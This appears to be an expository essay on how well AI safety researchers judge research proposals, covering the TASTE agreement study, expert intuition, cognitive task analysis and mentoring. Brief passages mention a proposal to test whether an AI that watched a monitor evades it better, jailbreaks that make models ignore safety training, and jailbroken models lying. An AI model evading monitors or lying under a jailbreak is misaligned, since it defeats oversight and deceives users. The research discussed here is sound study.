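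Reviewers have to justify themselves too, and a long form could make their judgments worse. Suppose Ruth has one strong piece of evidence about an applicant, such as nine good calls out of twelve, and two pages about degrees, hobbies and volunteering. If she expects Oskar to question her score, she may feel she has to use all of it, like the students who interpreted Robert's tennis. A shorter form would help. So would letting the other fund managers give a score before they see hers, because someone who knows the first reviewer's opinion is likely to drift towards it.

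Having to justify yourself probably does the most harm when a grant is up for renewal. A researcher whose first year went badly is in much the same position as Fox and Staw's decision-makers, who had insecure jobs and sceptical boards, and may ask for more money to prove that the original idea was right. A fund could say at the start that an unnamed outside reviewer will ask after a year why the project should continue. Moser's result suggests that this might make researchers more willing to stop.

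A fund could test some of these predictions on its own applicants. It could tell a random half, before they choose a project, that a reader whose views they don't know will question them about the choice, and tell the other half only after they have chosen. But to learn whether the early warning led to better projects, the fund would need reviewers who can agree on which projects are better.

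## How far do safety researchers' judgments agree?

Suppose a fund ran that experiment and asked Ruth and Oskar to judge the projects from each half. If they agreed no more often than chance, the fund couldn't tell from their judgments whether the early warning had helped, even if it had helped a lot. Agreement also matters to people who defend hunches, because if research taste is a skill, researchers who have it should usually prefer the same ideas, even when they judge them separately.

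### Where intuition earns trust

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Klein had long studied experts whose intuition worked, and Kahneman had run many experiments in which it failed. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that an intuition is worth trusting if it concerns something regular enough to predict and the person has had a good opportunity to learn the regularities, and that how sure the person feels is not a reliable guide.

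Fire commanders meet both conditions, because fires spread in recurring patterns and a commander soon sees whether a decision worked. Klein's team expected commanders to compare two options, but found that they usually thought of only one, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if they saw no problem.

Clinical psychologists have done much worse. In 1954, Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies, most of which compared clinicians with simple statistical formulas, and the formulas predicted better in almost every one. Lewis Goldberg later had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments, and on new cases the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician. The formula used no information that the clinician lacked, but it always gave the same answer for the same test results.

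Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expert judgment develops only under certain conditions. Some alignment work probably meets them. A researcher who trains small models several times a week learns what a broken training run looks like and finds out within hours whether a suspected bug was real. If that researcher says "something is wrong with the data" but can't explain why, colleagues should probably check it.

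Even researchers who run experiments get little correction on some of their intuitions. Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked expert statisticians, including two textbook authors, how many cases a study would need. The experts chose badly when they relied on intuition instead of calculating. Someone who runs too small an experiment may never learn that it was too small, because a lucky result looks just like a discovery.

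Choosing a research agenda meets neither condition well, because feedback is rare and any regularities researchers learn may stop holding as models become more capable. A judgment can also feel certain and be wrong. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt that he could tell how each would do. He still felt this way after the training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

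### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

The most direct test of whether safety researchers share the same taste seems to be in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026). The researchers ran it to find out whether AI models could judge safety research proposals, and they needed human judgments for comparison.

The team started from 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have led to these proposals, then wrote new proposals answering such questions. After several rounds of selection, the team had 45 questions with three proposals each, or 135 proposals in all. One proposal was to test whether an AI that has watched a monitoring system at work can evade it better than one that has only read its specification.

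Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals, four to each question. They gave a 1 to a typical idea from a language model and a 5 to one worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair and revised their scores. This let Baig and colleagues compare each researcher's preferences with those of two people that researcher hadn't talked to.

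| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All levels | 53% | 49% |

Two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, so the researchers' private preferences agreed hardly more often than guesses would.

This may make safety researchers look like worse judges than they are. One model wrote all the proposals, and the selection had removed most of the bad ones. About 72% of the scores were a 2 or a 3. If two proposals are about equally good, even excellent judges may disagree about which is better. A fund's applications probably vary more in quality, and reviewers would presumably agree about the hopeless ones.

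### What discussion changed

Agreement across all confidence levels fell slightly after discussion, from 53% to 49%, though the drop could easily be chance. The 68% therefore does not show that discussion helps people judge better. Fewer than one in five comparisons after discussion came from strongly confident judgments, and in the rest the researchers agreed less often than before.

Discussion made researchers' confidence a better predictor of whether they agreed with the other pair. Before discussion, those who felt strongly confident agreed only slightly more often than those who felt unsure (59% against 56%), which fits Kahneman and Klein's warning that feelings of certainty are an unreliable guide to accuracy. Afterwards, the gap was 22 percentage points.

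This could have happened without anyone changing their mind about which proposal was better. Suppose a researcher has ten strongly confident preferences, and the other pair shares six of them. In the discussion, the researcher learns that two of the remaining four depended on a paper they had misremembered, and lowers their confidence in those two to medium. Agreement on the strongly confident preferences rises from 60% to 75% (six of eight). Agreement at medium confidence probably falls, because that group has gained two preferences the other pair doesn't share.

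Partners may also have influenced each other. If Ruth persuades Oskar to prefer one proposal while two other reviewers convince each other that its rival is better, reviewers will agree more with their partners but less with people in other pairs.

Baig and colleagues checked whether averaging the partners' original scores would have given the same benefit. It gave 57% agreement, so the conversations seem to have added something. But averaging can't identify which judgments a researcher should be less sure of, so this check doesn't show that people's preferences improved.

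The rise from 59% to 68% is also based on only 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after, so it could be luck. Seven researchers were still strongly confident about some preferences, and all seven agreed with the other pair more often on those than on their original preferences as a whole. However, one of them supplied 30 of the 58 comparisons in this breakdown, and that researcher's agreement rose only from 59% to 62%. The other six had two to eight comparisons each.

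### Why the researchers disagreed

The team recorded the discussions and had an AI model, Claude Fable 5, sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 23%, the researchers had different empirical expectations, for instance about whether a technique would work outside the conditions of the experiment. In 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. In 17%, one of the researchers had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. In 6%, both found the text confusing, and in 5%, it was unclear how far a proposal had to answer the question. The remaining 19% had other causes.

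More time would probably have prevented many of the misreadings, because the researchers had about six minutes to judge each proposal alone and four to discuss it. But different expectations and weights account for 44% of the disagreements, and careful reading wouldn't remove those.

One pair disagreed about proposals on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. One researcher liked a plan to check whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces, because it was a simple first step that other work could build on. The other found it unoriginal and preferred a different proposal, citing research which found that jailbroken models sometimes lie. They explained their reasons and understood each other, but both kept their original rankings.

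An experiment could in principle settle a disagreement between reviewers about whether a technique will work, but not one about how much originality should count. A fund can decide how much originality counts and tell reviewers before they start. It helps if reviewers give their reasons, because scores of 2 and 4 alone don't show which kind of disagreement they have.

### How 53% became 77%

To test AI models, Baig and colleagues needed pairs of proposals with a fairly clear winner. They kept only pairs where one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. Among proposals answering the same question, this raised agreement from 68% to 83% but left only 18 comparisons.

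They therefore also paired proposals that answered different questions. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so in many cases they used one person's score for the first and someone else's for the second. This produced 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Limiting each proposal to ten appearances left 92 pairs. Excluding ties, the researchers from the other discussion pairs agreed with the preferred answer 77% of the time.

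The 77% figure depends a good deal on how the team calculated it. Baig and colleagues report 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, but about 70% when they left out the four proposals that appeared most often. One researcher also supplied the preferred answer for 38 of the 92 pairs. The 77% estimates how often others agree when one researcher sees a big difference between two proposals and, after discussion, feels sure of it. For an ordinary pair from the same collection, the better estimate is still about 50%.

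The team also had reviewers compare proposals by people with proposals by AI, without discussion or confidence ratings. Each kind won about half the time. This doesn't show that the AI's proposals were as good, because the reviewers agreed with each other only about half the time, and reviewers that inconsistent would produce a tie even if one kind were much better. Baig and colleagues attribute the result mostly to noise. A fund testing how early warnings affect its applicants could easily get the same uninformative tie.

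On the 92 selected pairs, Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models tested, choosing the preferred proposal 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 chose it 51% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, and each figure has a margin of error of about ten points. The comparison somewhat favours the people, who had talked to a partner, whereas the models judged alone. Models also tended to choose whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on that. When Fable 5 could see the questions, it chose the preferred proposal in 69% of pairs that answered different questions but only 31% of the 18 pairs that answered the same one. Stronger models have come out since, but nobody seems to have published their scores.

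### Agreeing about arguments

Experts agreed much more closely when they judged arguments. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) address questions with no accessible right answer and no accepted method for finding one, including many in ethics and AI safety. They suspected that people who disagree on the answer might still agree on whether an objection is good. They collected short position statements and critiques of them, and rated each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales, including how central the point it attacks is to the position, how well it refutes that point, how much of it is true, and how good it is overall.

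In one example, the position is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique was that the first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise only reports what she believes, and three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. The moral claim enters through the second premise, because calling all her beliefs true means accepting her moral beliefs too. The same raters gave a critique with this point 0.95, 1 and 1.

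To measure agreement, four people separately rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their ratings. Their instructions were to change a rating only because of something about the argument, not merely because others disagreed. On a measure that combines the scales, each person's first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13 on average, and their final ratings differed by 0.06 to 0.07. GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed by 0.17.

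Raters who held opposite views about a critique's conclusion could still largely agree on how strong the critique was. One of the three large disagreements that remained was over a critique of the claim that poverty doesn't reduce a person's freedom. The critique relied on the intuition that someone born without legs is no freer to walk than someone whose government removed their legs. Its overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, partly because raters differed on how compelling they found the comparison.

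This is encouraging for people who favour explicit reasoning. If the applicant with the question about shifting concepts wrote out an argument, Ruth and Oskar might agree on which objections to it succeed, even if they still disagreed about funding the project. Judging an objection usually doesn't require predicting whether a technique will work or weighing novelty against usefulness, the two biggest sources of disagreement in the TASTE discussions.

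The difference may have more mundane explanations, however. Cooper's raters had a very detailed scoring guide, worked closely together, and spent about twice as long discussing each item as the TASTE researchers did. AI models wrote about half of the critiques, and many of those were easy to recognise as weak. The two projects also measured agreement differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

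By August 2026 the collection contained 1,461 arguments and 2,140 ratings. Epoch AI explains that a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that the best possible model would score roughly 85, because the experts' ratings are noisy. The index combines these scores with two other tests of reasoning. Opus 5 led it with 73.6, against an estimated maximum of about 91.

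Opus 5, which scored 51% on TASTE, can apparently judge arguments fairly well without being able to predict which proposals researchers will prefer. That would make sense if research taste involves more than following arguments. But it could also mean that the preferences in TASTE are largely those of a few individuals, with little shared taste for a model to learn.

### Counting citations instead

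In *TastyBench*, Mahajan, Yilin and yix (2025) used citations instead of asking experts. They ranked 38 papers from early 2024, all on training language models with reinforcement learning, by how quickly other papers had cited them over 15 months. They then gave AI models short descriptions of the ideas and asked which project in each pair a researcher should pursue. The models predicted the ranking badly, even when the question mentioned citations.

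The team had doubts about using citations as the measure. Papers may collect citations because their authors are famous or had a lot of computing power, and the sample contained only published work that had succeeded. The team also didn't test any people, so perhaps nobody can do this well. Citations have a further problem in alignment because they reflect what other researchers found useful. Bob's work would probably get more of them than Alice's, and citation counts can't be used to test Wentworth's complaint that the field rewards the wrong work.

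### How many reviewers can be right

Low agreement limits how accurate reviewers can be on average. Suppose one proposal in every pair is better. If two reviewers disagree about 47 pairs out of 100, one of them must be wrong each time. Together they make at least 47 mistakes in 200 judgments, so their average accuracy can't be more than 76.5%. At 68% agreement, the limit is 84%.

The reviewers' accuracy is probably lower than these limits. If both reviewers are right with probability p and make their mistakes independently, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 53% then implies that each is right about 62% of the time, and 68% agreement implies 80%. Reviewers who are right 62% of the time could still be useful to a fund, because a majority vote of nine of them, judging independently, would be right about 77% of the time. But 53% agreement is close enough to the 50% expected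 from chance that the researchers may have had no skill on these pairs, in which case adding more of them wouldn't help.

The calculation also assumes there is a right answer. When reviewers disagree because one cares more about novelty, both may be right by their own standards. If one reviewer is excellent and the others are guessing, any two of them will agree about half the time, and the fund can't tell from the scores alone which one to listen to.

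High agreement sets no minimum for accuracy. Two reviewers who always choose the worse proposal agree 100% of the time. People who trained in the same places are likely to share some mistakes, and a programme can increase agreement by admitting people who think like its mentors. About 394 applicants to one round of MATS took a test of research taste, according to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*

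The TASTE researchers all came through MATS or Constellation, a research centre for AI safety. They were told to judge the ideas as a mentor in Anthropic's fellowship would, and to give a 5 to ideas that would make a good post on Anthropic's alignment blog. Their agreement may therefore have been about what Anthropic's mentors like. All the proposals were for experimental projects of about four months, so the results are weak evidence of how reviewers would judge a year-long theoretical project on shifting concepts.

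Kahneman and Klein face a similar problem when they study experts whose performance nobody has measured. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by asking the people who work with them, but Kahneman and Klein also want evidence that these opinions reflect real success. Firefighters can say that a fire would have spread less if a certain captain had been there. Alignment researchers can name colleagues whose taste they admire, but they can't yet point to a dangerous AI that those colleagues made safe. Scoring researchers' predictions about their own experiments would provide some of the missing evidence, though only about questions the experiments can answer.

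## Can experts' unspoken knowledge be drawn out?

Experienced researchers who can't say why they hold a hunch can often remember what they saw, expected and did, and a good interviewer may be able to piece together part of their judgment from that. Reviewers could then check that part, whereas now they have to accept or reject the whole hunch. Colleagues may still conclude that the researcher's reason is out of reach. Kulveit's comparison with AlphaGo also suggests this, because nobody could ask the program's network why it favoured a position, but people can often recall things that help explain their judgments.

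Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview and observation methods for drawing out what experts notice and decide but don't say. Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, traces the name to the late 1970s, when machines were taking over repetitive physical work and leaving people with more of the thinking. Older task analysis mostly recorded what workers visibly did, which was little help in training someone whose main job was to judge a situation. Asking experts to explain their work wasn't enough either, because they leave a lot out.

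### What the surgeons didn't mention

For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three colorectal surgeons, all known as outstanding teachers, teaching colonoscopy to junior doctors. They asked the surgeons to think aloud and describe every step and decision as thoroughly as they could. An interviewer then watched the films, questioned the surgeons about what they had been thinking, and turned their answers into a list of 26 steps and 16 decisions, including how hard to push without causing harm.

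| Surgeon | Steps mentioned while teaching | Steps explained well enough to follow | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Sullivan and her co-authors think that years of practice make a skill automatic, so experts lose conscious access to parts of it. But the list came from interviews with the same three surgeons, so they could state these things when asked the right questions. The surgeons may have left out even more than the table suggests, because the list includes only what the interviews brought out. One person did all the interviews, and the team had no outside standard to check the list against.

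A later experiment at the same university, reported in *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), used a better standard. Three surgeons taught a cricothyrotomy, an operation that opens an emergency airway through the front of the neck, and the researchers compared their teaching with a list of 46 steps drawn from interviews with three other surgeons. On average, the teachers left out 73% of the decision steps and explained how to carry out only 13% of the actions. When interviewed, they described 20 of the 46 steps before prompting and 31 after it, so prompting recovered 11 of the 26 missing steps, or about 42%.

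Surgeons at least perform a procedure with known steps. The closest case to research judgment is probably *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?* (Feldon, 2010), in which psychology researchers with different amounts of experience designed simulated experiments and analysed the data. Their explanations of how they solved problems were largely inaccurate. Inaccurate statements were more common where people did more abstract thinking, such as building a mental model, and choosing a research problem takes a lot of abstract thinking. These errors are a bigger problem for a fund than the surgeons' omissions, because a reviewer may notice when an explanation is incomplete, but a wrong explanation can look complete.

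### Going back over one decision

One explanation for such mistakes is that people can report what they were paying attention to at the time but have to guess about anything else. Asking "Why did you choose this?" often leads people to guess. The critical decision method, which Gary Klein and his colleagues developed in the 1980s, relies more on questions about what someone saw, expected and did on a particular occasion.

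*Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes the stages of an interview meant to draw out an expert's knowledge. The interviewer first helps the expert choose an incident, preferably a recent one that someone with less experience would have handled badly. Cases where the expert made a mistake are also useful. The expert tells the whole story with few interruptions, and the interviewer then builds a timeline of what happened and what the expert could see at each moment. Building the timeline often exposes gaps and contradictions in the story.

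Next, they mark the decision points, where the expert could have acted differently, even if no alternative came to mind at the time. At each one, the interviewer asks which cues mattered, what the expert was trying to achieve, whether the situation resembled an earlier case, and what information was missing. The interviewer also asks what might have happened if the expert hadn't acted, and where a novice would have gone wrong. The last question is useful because experts often don't notice that they know something until they imagine someone who doesn't know it.

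In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) used the method with 26 fire officers, who had 23 years' experience on average, to examine 156 decision points in 32 incidents. The officers rarely felt that they had decided anything. At 127 of the points, they had recognised a familiar kind of situation and responded in the usual way.

One officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire, at the back. The water didn't work as he expected. He backed off and tried again, and noticed that the house was getting intensely hot and very quiet. He didn't know what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He attributed his decision to a "sixth sense".

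Klein and his co-authors offered a plainer explanation, which was that the officer had noticed the pattern was wrong without knowing the cause. A fire that hot is normally loud and dies down when sprayed with water, and this one didn't fit. Other firefighters can be taught to get out if it's hot and quiet and the water isn't working.

However, the interviewers supplied the explanation. The officer reported the heat, the quiet and the water's lack of effect, and they inferred that the mismatch had prompted his order. They admit that much of their analysis was inference and that introspection gives no direct access to mental processes. To avoid leading the officers, they first looked for signs that an officer had compared options or followed a rule. They asked about other ways of deciding only if they found none.

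The interviews also made general advice more exact. Firefighters know they have to get water to the source of a fire. One officer thought he was doing this and waited for the white smoke that shows a fire is going out. When none had appeared after about 30 seconds, he began to doubt that he knew where the source was. Trainees can learn from his account to look for white smoke within about that time.

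Militello reports some evidence that such accounts are reliable. In one set of interviews, people described their incidents the same way three and five months later, though people can repeat a mistaken story. An independent group of nurses judged the findings from interviews with other nurses accurate, useful and specific, and existing training materials lacked some of what those interviews brought out.

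### A shorter version

A critical decision interview can take two hours and needs a practised interviewer. Militello and Rob Hutton published Applied Cognitive Task Analysis in 1998 because the US Navy wanted a method its instructors could use without a background in psychology. The method has three tools, which people can use separately.

For the task diagram, the expert breaks a job into three to six steps and says which take difficult thinking. This usually takes 20 minutes or less. In the knowledge audit, the expert gives short examples of particular skills, such as spotting an anomaly or improvising, so nobody has to find one rich incident. In the simulation interview, the expert works through a prepared case, and the interviewer then asks about the cues, the actions and the errors a beginner would be likely to make at each major event.

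Militello tested the tools on 23 graduate students who were new to cognitive task analysis. After a six-hour workshop, the students interviewed firefighters or naval electronic warfare technicians. Subject experts and cognitive psychologists rated the results, and their ratings suggested that the students had drawn out relevant and accurate information about how the interviewees think. So beginners can get usable material, but this doesn't show that the short version of the method draws out as much as the long one.

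The simulation interview could suit alignment research because different researchers can respond to the same case. Cognitive task analysis usually involves only a few people, but Militello, Salwei and colleagues adapted it for 102 anaesthesiologists working through simulated emergencies (*Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*). A fund could give ten researchers the same fictional project diary and ask them where they would have stopped and what made them think so. TASTE scores could show only whether researchers reached the same verdict, but these interviews would also show whether they noticed the same things.

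### Does it improve training?

A meta-analysis compared training based on cognitive task analysis, an interview method, with training that drew its content from other sources. Overall, people given the interview-based training scored 0.87 standard deviations higher. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in that group would do better than about 81% of the others.

But there were relatively few controlled studies to combine, and the effect varied a lot with the interview method and the setting. Practitioners also adapt the interviews to each project, so a good result in one hospital may depend on who asked the questions. Trainees can improve even if the interviews misdescribe how experts think. For example, a checklist that reminds a junior doctor to look at the right thing will help whether or not the senior doctor consciously looks at it.

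Militello helped build training for doctors at a children's hospital, based on interviews about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Militello reports that the training improved both recognition of sepsis and patients' outcomes.

### Letting an AI look for the pattern

Researchers may be able to draw out unspoken knowledge by studying what experts do instead of asking them to explain it. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried this with maths tutors. They gave 320 conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, and had it write down the steps in the experts' thinking. Each conversation ended with a pupil's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and an expert's reply. Cho and colleagues could compare the model's steps with a three-step guide that earlier researchers had produced by interviewing four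 expert tutors.

The researchers gave the guides to people who had never tutored maths and asked them to reply to new mistakes. On a ten-point scale, novices with no guide scored 0.84 points below the experts. Those with the interview-based guide scored 0.43 points below, and those with the model's guide scored about the same as the experts.

Most of the improvement over the interview-based guide was in how caring the replies sounded. The difference in usefulness could have been due to chance. The model's guide told tutors to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the replies opened with something like "Good try". In the interview-based guide, encouraging the pupil was one of ten strategies listed under a single step. So the experts had said that encouragement mattered, but the guide made it easy to miss. When the model had to fit its own guide into three steps, its advantage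 over the interview-based guide disappeared.

GPT-4o also graded the replies. Its rankings correlated fairly well with those of eight experienced tutors (0.71), but less well on usefulness (0.54). Nobody tested whether pupils learned more. The experiment is decent evidence that a model can find a teachable pattern in what experts do, but weaker evidence that the experts couldn't have described that pattern themselves.

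This would be harder to do with research choices, because an alignment researcher may change projects only a few times a year. The model's guides gave unstable results when the model had only one to three conversations to learn from, and even with a dozen project changes, many patterns could fit. But researchers also make hundreds of smaller choices, such as which experiment to run next, and a model might learn something from those if anyone recorded them.

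### An invented interview

In an invented case, Ines builds lie detectors for language models, which are small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict when it is stating something false. After six weeks, her detector was right 94% of the time, but she dropped it to study how researchers collect the false statements they train such detectors on. Her funder asks why she abandoned a project that was going well, and she says it felt like a dead end.

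An interviewer asks her to recount the last week and builds a timeline from her notes. On Monday, she tried the detector on new subjects and it scored 91%. On Wednesday, she tried it on questions that the model was too weak to answer, and it scored 89%. She ran nothing on Thursday and stopped on Friday. She and the interviewer mark two decision points on the timeline, leaving the old project and choosing the new one.

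| Question | Ines's answer | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|
| What did you notice before you stopped? | The 89%. The model didn't know those answers, so it couldn't have been lying. | Her dated results |
| What had you expected? | About 50%, the same as tossing a coin. | Whether she wrote this down before the test |
| Did it remind you of anything? | I once built a classifier for angry reviews, and it turned out to be counting exclamation marks. | Whether a classifier that sees only the text does as well as her detector |
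| What else could you have done? | Cleaned up the data and carried on for another two months. | Whether someone who has built such a data set agrees |
| What would have kept you on the project? | Anything under 60% on Wednesday. | Whether a second model gives the same result |
| What would a beginner have done? | Seen the 94% and started writing the paper. | Whether published detectors have passed Wednesday's test |
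| Why this new project and not another one? | I don't know. It was the thing that annoyed me. | Nothing yet |

"It felt like a dead end" has become a claim that the detector was picking up the wording of false statements. A reviewer could test this in an afternoon by training a classifier on the text alone. If it also scores around 90%, Ines probably had good reason to stop, even if Wednesday's result wasn't her actual reason. If it does no better than chance, she was probably wrong about the wording, and the model may have encoded more about which statements were false than she thought.

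The interview got much less out of her about the new project. This may be common, because a researcher can react to particular results from an old project, while a new one hasn't produced any. Unfortunately, grant reviewers mostly have to judge new projects.

The applicant with the question about shifting concepts might still have something useful to tell such an interviewer. The applicant feels that other approaches all avoid something. The interviewer could take the last three proposals that produced this feeling and ask at which sentence in each it began, rather than asking why the question is central. If all three sentences assume that an AI's concepts stay fixed, a reviewer can check whether the proposals depend on that assumption. If the sentences have nothing in common, the feeling may not be about concepts.

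### Journals and interviews in alignment

Nobody seems to have published a full cognitive task analysis of alignment researchers, but several people have tried less formal approaches. LessWrong's *Research Taste* entry lists a research journal that Thomas Kwa published with Adrià Garriga-Alonso in November 2023. It also lists an April 2024 post by Ethan Perez, Henry Sleight and Mikita Balesni on how Perez chooses alignment projects, and a May 2024 interview in which Chi Nguyen used Caspar Oesterheld's work as a case study in conceptual research.

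In many of the other posts on the list, researchers give advice on how to do research. If alignment researchers describe their methods no better than Feldon's psychologists did, newcomers who follow this advice may be copying methods the researchers don't use themselves. An interviewer who sticks to one project can at least ask what the researcher did in a given week.

Journals are useful because people write them before knowing how things will turn out. Someone interviewed a year later may remember doubting a project that failed, but a dated entry shows whether they did. Tekofsky's *Research Journals* contains weekly notes from six months of learning about AI safety, on subjects from types of alignment problem to collective intelligence. Readers can see what Tekofsky was thinking about at the time without relying on a tidier account written later.

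People write down in journals only what they notice themselves thinking, the same limitation Sullivan's surgeons showed when they thought aloud. An entry that reads "dropped the detector, bored with it" doesn't explain much, but it could help an interviewer build a timeline and might remind the researcher what happened that day. A fund could ask its researchers to spend five minutes on an entry whenever they change direction, noting the options they considered, what they had just seen, and what they expect to happen next.

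A published account can also start a useful argument. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* looks back on his work there. One commenter accepted that it made sense for Kwa to turn to more concrete problems if early work on basic confusions hadn't seemed useful to him, but disagreed with many of his particular claims, including a remark about how neuroscientists expected a new scanning technology to change their field. Readers could weigh that disagreement for themselves, but it was about whether a kind of research is worth doing, which people can argue about without knowing what first led Kwa to his view.

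### Cost, invented reasons and bad judgment

Sullivan and colleagues estimate that capturing one hour of expertise takes a trained analyst 30 to 35 hours. Klein's fire interviews lasted about two hours, usually with two interviewers, and the analysis took another three to seven hours, for a total of 7 to 11 hours of work per incident. At that rate, a fund with 100 applicants would need 700 to 1,100 hours, or roughly four to six months of one person's full-time work. It could more sensibly interview only the few applicants its reviewers disagree about, since 11 hours isn't much time for a $60,000 decision.

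Such interviews help experts who are bad at explaining themselves, but articulate experts still have an advantage. Klein and MacGregor warn that less verbal experts may avoid taking part even when they are the best qualified, and that organisations may judge expertise by rank or years of service.

The person may also invent an answer. Psychologists have found that people can sincerely give reasons that didn't influence them, and an interviewer who keeps asking for cues will probably get some. Applicants have more reason to invent cues than Klein's fire officers did, because they are asking for money. It would help to interview someone else who was there, as Klein's team did for one fire, or to ask about a project that went badly. A reviewer can also test the stated cue directly, as with Ines's detector, without settling whether it was the real cause of the hunch.

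Even a perfect account of an expert's reasoning may describe a bad judgment. Luchins (2012), in *Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge*, describes pathologists who examined biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded various features and then rated how severe each case was. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the features they had recorded predicted survival. An interviewer might have drawn out both the features and the way the pathologists combined them, but it took survival records to show that they were combining useful features badly.

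A fund could do something similar with the cues that make researchers drop projects. After a few years of interviews and journals, it could check which cues had predicted failed experiments. But it couldn't check the cues that make a problem seem important, because alignment doesn't yet have anything like survival records.

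## Learning research taste from mentors

Experts can sometimes pass on a skill that they can't describe even when interviewed. In 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that worked at ordinary air pressure, and several British laboratories tried to build their own. The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed the scientists and reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that nobody had succeeded from written sources alone. Every team that succeeded had been in touch with people who already had a working laser, and advice from a middleman who had never built one wasn't enough. Visitors to a laboratory with a working laser can copy a habit, such as keeping certain wires short, without anyone noticing that it matters.

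The British teams could see at once whether they had learned the skill, because a laser either fires or doesn't. They also knew it was possible to build one, since someone already had. Collins's study is good evidence about how people learn a difficult technique, but research taste also involves deciding what is worth attempting.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) argues that people can learn tacit skills by trial and error, but less efficiently than from a mentor. The difference is probably larger for choosing research problems than for most skills, because a single trial can take months.

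### Good mentors attract good students

*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) looks for the effects of mentoring in the careers of 37,157 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. Talented students seek out talented mentors, so a great scientist's students would probably do well even if they learned nothing from the mentor. Assigning doctoral students to mentors at random would solve this problem but could harm the students' careers.

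The researchers instead grouped mentors who were similar on 11 measures, including field, citations, number of students and rank of university. In each group, one mentor later won a scientific prize. The prize couldn't have attracted students who graduated before it was awarded, so if those students did better than the other mentors' students, their mentor may have taught them something.

Students of the future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize and 4.4 times as likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, these ratios fell to 2.1 and 1.4. Some adjustments, such as the one for the students' citations, may have removed part of the effect of good mentoring.

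The future winners' students don't seem to have started out ahead. They got first jobs at similarly ranked universities, and other scientists cited them less often early in their careers (28 times a year, against 37 for the other students). They overtook the others about ten years after graduating. But a student choosing between two laboratories might notice over lunch that one professor had better ideas, which wouldn't be recorded in a database. Prizewinners can also nominate their former students for prizes, even decades later.

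Ma and colleagues also found that students did best when they studied different topics from their mentors and wrote few of their papers with them. The odds of winning a prize were about 4.5 times lower for students who wrote every paper with their mentor than for those who wrote none with them. This may be partly because successful scientists keep publishing for decades after leaving their mentors, which reduces the share of their papers that are joint.

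Zeng, Bu and colleagues (2026) largely avoid this problem in *Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training* by counting joint papers only from training and the first few years after it. Among 239,931 pairs of mentors and students in the biosciences, students who wrote a larger share of their papers with their mentor published more in highly cited journals during training but less afterwards. Those who kept some of their old topics in the first years after training tended to publish more later, although this looked less helpful over longer periods. A student might therefore do well to start from the mentor's topics and move away gradually. But weaker students may need more help from their mentors, which would produce the same pattern.

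### What Nanda thinks a mentor can teach

Neel Nanda thinks research taste is mostly learned, though talent helps. He uses "taste" for all the judgment calls in a project, from choosing the problem to deciding whether an odd result is worth a second look. He divides it into four parts. Intuition is the quick feeling that an idea is promising or a waste of time. A conceptual framework is the knowledge of the field that lets a researcher explain that feeling or overrule it. The strategic picture covers which problems matter and what other people have tried. Conviction keeps a researcher going when experiments fail, but Nanda warns that people generally become confident in their intuitions long before those intuitions are good.

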